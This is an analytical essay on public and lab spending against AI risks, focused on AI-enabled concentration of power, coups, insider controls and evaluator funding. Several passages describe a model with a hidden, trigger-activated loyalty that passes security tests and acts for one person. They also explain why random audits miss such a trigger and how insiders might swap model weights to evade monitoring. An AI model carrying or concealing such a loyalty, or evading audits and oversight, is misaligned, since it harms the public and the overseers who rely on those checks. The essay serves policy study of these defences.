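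The investigations will also compete with routine work for staff. If each took six people for a year, the two would occupy 30% of a safety unit of 40. European politicians were already impatient. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

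The summer's incidents explain which companies the Commission questioned in October and what it asked, but the EU's enforcement powers come from a law passed in 2024, before the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the AI Office was also briefing its advisory forum on AI incidents and on AI that does AI research. So far the incidents have changed the AI Office's work more visibly than its budget.

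### Nine million euros and thirty billion

The EU is also planning AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running AI models. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes a target of more than €30 billion in investment, about 3,300 times the value of the safety tender.

The ratio of about 3,300 to 1 is misleading. The €30 billion is a target for total investment, including private money, and investors expect to earn much of it back by selling computing time. It would pay for buildings, chips and power connections that last for years. The €9.08 million is public money for expert services, and it excludes the AI Office's own staff and the EU's research grants. The cost of testing a model also doesn't rise in proportion to spending on data centres.

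A fairer comparison would use public money per year on both sides. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the €30 billion were public and governments paid it over five years, or €2 billion a year. The tender comes to about €3 million a year, and a 40-person safety unit might cost €6 million a year, for a total of €9 million a year. The gigafactories would still get more than 200 times as much.

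That gap makes cost a weak reason for keeping the safety unit small. On the same assumptions, expanding the unit to 160 people would cost an extra €18 million a year, or less than 1% of the public money for gigafactories. The gap doesn't prove that the EU spends too little on AI risks, since the right amount depends on what more testing would achieve.

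## Concentration of power: what has been spent and on what

None of the EU's six contracts is mainly about concentration of power. It is the only one of the four threats in the first section for which no lab or government described so far has a dedicated programme. Governments do spend money on one version of the threat, in which a rival state takes the lead in AI and uses it to dominate other countries. They spend much less on the risk that a country's own leaders, or the head of an AI company, could use AI to escape the checks on them.

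*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) listed the threat two years before Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their paper on AI-enabled coups. The 2023 paper describes how governments could use AI to watch a whole population without needing millions of willing officials, and how companies could use it to strengthen their hold on politics. Davidson and colleagues focus on the narrower danger of a small group seizing control of a state and propose specific measures against it.

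### How AI could remove the need for supporters

Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. Real people influence one another, so the true numbers would differ, but a smaller plot is much easier to keep secret.

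Each of the three routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe would reduce the number of people needed to carry it out. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. A model secretly loyal to one person could pass its security tests, be installed in military robots or government software, and later act on that person's behalf. A few people with sole access to the strongest models could use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into computer systems, while everyone who might stop them had weaker AI.

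An automated army would also be a tempting target for hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber attack on such an army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks on a conventional army can only weaken it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how labs use their own models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have exclusive, unrestricted use of their company's next AI system. Without outside oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves.

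Labs already have models that nobody else can use. In August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, and its staff were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Every lab has to test a model before selling it, so the conditions for exclusive access arise in the normal course of business and aren't a sign of a plot. The risk depends on how long they last and how far ahead the private model is.

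For now, competition limits that advantage. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. She worries about what happens if AI starts to improve itself quickly and armies come to depend on AI for defence. The pseudonymous author nonplus is less worried about companies acting alone, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it. Their disagreement depends partly on whether the government could still do that if its army ran on the company's models.

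### What the remedies would use up

Davidson and colleagues propose measures for both labs and governments. The main burden of most of these measures would be staff time, compute and lost freedom rather than cash.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Labs and outside auditors | Specialist staff, and access to training data and model weights |
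| Rules on how a lab uses its own models | Labs | Monitoring compute, and slower work for staff who lose unrestricted access |
| Sharing the strongest models with several independent groups | Labs | Compute, and some of the lab's lead over competitors |
| Limits on government use of AI | Legislatures and courts | Legislators' and judges' time, and less freedom for officials |
| Buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers | Governments | Duplicate contracts and more complicated systems |

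Audits for hidden loyalties are the most technically difficult. A loyalty could stay inactive until a particular person gives a particular instruction. If one in a billion questions would trigger it, an auditor who asked a million at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Auditors therefore need to examine how the lab trained the model and who changed the training data, as well as the model's answers.

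Twenty specialists would cost only about $4 million a year at the $203,000 per person in NIST's 2027 request. Getting a lab to show them its training data, or an army its software, would be much harder than paying them.

Money is an imperfect measure of how seriously an organisation takes the threat of concentrated power. A law against replacing soldiers with machines loyal to one person could reduce that threat more than a large research programme, yet barely appear in a budget. Any assessment therefore has to include rules and access rights as well as spending.

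### Anthropic's rules for its own chief executive

Anthropic discusses concentration of power as part of the broader threat that AI could automate research and development. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) warned that very rapid progress could change who holds power within and between countries. Its example was an authoritarian state gaining a lead it could use to wage war and watch its citizens. Anthropic thought the value at stake could be "a multiple" of that in any of its other threat models, including biological weapons, though its staff did not agree on a probability.

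The safeguards Anthropic listed against this threat were monitoring what its models could do and checking them for dangerous goals, whereas the biological threat had classifiers, bounties and vetted exemptions. This threat would have received the largest share of Anthropic's safety budget if potential harm were the only criterion, but Anthropic reasonably judged the risk very low because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate research.

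The evidence for that judgment was mixed. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. They said it couldn't manage a vague task for a week or judge which work mattered most.

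Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also from February, went further on insiders. It recommended that labs with models able to automate research stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading the rules on internal use. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues want, but Anthropic recommended it for the whole industry without committing to it itself. Version 3.0 also left the final decision on whether a risk assessment was adequate to the chief executive and one other officer, who then had to inform the board.

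Money was one obstacle to stronger controls. Anthropic said in its February report that defending against the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 does not cover required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It did not say how large those investments would need to be.

Anthropic has since started to pay for some of this protection. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights, which would make it harder for an insider to secretly substitute another model. Both projects also protect against theft and misbehaving models, and the roadmap gives no budget or staff numbers for either. The public version doesn't say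 who would receive an alert about a senior executive.

Anthropic no longer regularly checks a representative sample of its later training data against its constitution, the published document that describes how Claude should behave. This was the nearest thing to a routine audit for hidden loyalties. Anthropic stopped the regular checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later repeat also found nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save staff time if the main concern was honest mistakes. The findings are less reassuring about a deliberate attempt to plant a hidden loyalty, since a skilled insider would try to keep the altered data out of any sample or make it look harmless.

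In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately judged the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", such as a hidden loyalty, to be low. But concentration of power still had no heading of its own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the August report's three threats as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI and Meta have no threshold for concentration of power either. OpenAI's category for AI that improves itself covers some of the same capabilities as Anthropic's automated research threshold, so a test result in that category could lead OpenAI to strengthen its security. But it would not necessarily limit what OpenAI's own executives could do with the model.

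### Little in government research plans

Governments give concentration of power even less attention. The British and American testing bodies do not list it among their published priorities, and Britain's October 2026 package sets aside no money for it. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess it only if they themselves identify it as a systemic risk.

Labs also have little reason to ask governments for this money. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) called for public investment to make society more resilient, and its examples were biological and cyber attacks. It would also require labs to test their models, admit outside evaluators and answer to the government. Those duties could help expose a plot inside a company, but they would also give the government more power over AI.

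Nonprofits have therefore done much of the work of describing the threat. Forethought, a small research nonprofit, published both the coups paper and nonplus's estimates. Donors can fund such analysis and the development of auditing methods, but they can't require a lab to admit auditors or an army to use several suppliers.

### The version that gets money

In nonplus's estimates, the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Governments spend heavily on preventing the first and almost nothing on preventing the second.

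*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why even a small lead might matter. Suppose AI capability in two countries follows the same path, with one country three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then six, then three. The leader is still about 19% ahead after the first year, but nine months later it is twice as capable as its rival. Nobody knows whether growth will speed up like this, or for how long, but the possibility gives governments a reason to compete for a lead of a few months.

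The United States tries to keep that advantage mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which sensitive technologies companies may sell abroad and investigates smuggling. Congress gave it $235 million in 2026, 25% more than the year before, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the increase, and cites reports that underfunding at the bureau had contributed to widespread smuggling of American chips into China.

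The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for 2027 proposes $414.2 million, a rise of 76%. The $179 million increase is about 18 times what the testing centre got in 2026.

Neither amount includes a separate figure for AI chips. The bureau also controls exports of machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and many other goods, and one investigator may work on several kinds of case. Work on AI chips would receive $41 million if it took a tenth of the proposed budget and $207 million if it took half. Concern about smuggling suggests that chips are a major reason for the increase, but the committee says only that the money will protect "valuable, advanced technologies from foreign adversaries".

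That justification is also too general to show that an AI threat model shaped the budget. The bureau is much older than the current concern about AI, and a government could want to keep its best technology from a military rival without having any view about superintelligence. The AI threat model adds urgency, because a lead of a few months would matter less if growth were steady.

Export controls do not protect against a coup at home. They could be part of a policy that makes one easier, if a government trying to stay ahead of a rival puts the best models and most of the chips into a single project run by a few people.

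### A public supply of computing power

The National AI Research Resource comes closest to a public counterweight to the companies. This shared American system, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of a bill to make it permanent, argued that without it advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported. The House science committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026.

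Congress provided $30 million for the resource in 2026. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September, or $30 million about every seven hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the whole $30 million would rent about 1,140 chips for a year, or roughly two for each of 500 research projects.

At this size, the resource can't stop a few companies from controlling most of the compute or train a model that competes with theirs. It could still help outsiders check on those companies. For example, a university team with a few chips can plant a hidden loyalty in a small downloadable model, then test methods for finding it. The resource also relies on the companies it is supposed to counterbalance, since Microsoft, Nvidia and others have contributed computing to the pilot.

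Funding for 2027 is uncertain. Obernolte's bill would give the resource a legal basis but no money. The Senate committee proposes $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, but the committee's summary doesn't mention the resource. The foundation could pay for it out of that total, and doubling the resource's budget to $60 million would take about another 0.3% of the total.

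### Why there is so little money

One explanation is that there is no agreed test for concentration of power. In February Anthropic planned to treat automated research as dangerous once a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. That threshold measures how fast AI is advancing. It doesn't measure whether ten people control a model or ten million people use it, which is what concentration of power depends on.

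The measurement problem is real, but it can't be the whole explanation. Labs could track how many people can use their best model without monitoring, how many months pass before outsiders get something as good, and how much of the training data a second team has reviewed. These measures would show whether conditions were becoming more favorable to a coup, though they wouldn't give its probability. Loss of control has no agreed test either, yet Britain has raised £27 million for research on it, and the EU is paying contractors to develop tests for it because good ones don't exist yet.

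Even the existing test might not have released much money. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, around the time it wants its monitoring of insiders to be ready, so there is little room for delay if that forecast is right.

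Another explanation is that the money is counted in other budgets. Courts, legislatures, election officials and competition authorities have always limited the powerful, and they don't need an AI programme to stop a president from ignoring a court order. If a judge blocked an agency from using AI illegally, the cost would appear in the accounts as an ordinary case. This probably explains part of the gap, and it means that total spending on preventing concentration of power is much larger than AI budgets suggest.

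But these bodies were designed for plots that need many people. A court may hear about an illegal order from an official who refused to carry it out, but it may hear nothing if an AI system carries out the order. To deal with hidden loyalties, a court or parliamentary committee would need the right to examine models and staff who can do it, and hiring them would be a new expense. The Senate's bill would give the Justice Department's litigating divisions $1 billion, but the additional resources that the committee mentions are for tackling fraud in federal programmes.

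Critics of the labs and governments are likely to explain the pattern of spending by saying that the people who would have to pay are among the possible culprits. The pattern fits that explanation well. Money is available to counter a foreign rival, while Anthropic's proposed limits on chief executives are a recommendation to the industry. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment, signed by AI executives and President Trump on 29 September 2026, under which audits are left to the companies' own boards and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

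A president has good reason to check a company that might become more powerful than the state, yet the American government spends only $30 million on a public alternative to private compute. Officials may agree with nonplus that they could stop a company whenever they needed to, and so think spending more would be wasteful. They may also fear the companies less than they want their help against China.

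Powerful people sometimes pay for limits on themselves. Governments fund courts that rule against them, and Anthropic has let in outside reviewers, on terms that have improved. When METR staff reviewed the company's account of misalignment, they had only its internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything. For the review of automated research a few weeks later, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether they mattered to its findings.

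Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support outside evaluators, including who should fund them. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the labs but more dependent on governments, whose leaders are involved in most of the risk that nonplus describes. If several countries and companies funded evaluators through a body that none of them controlled, it would be harder for any one of them to silence an evaluator by cutting its budget.
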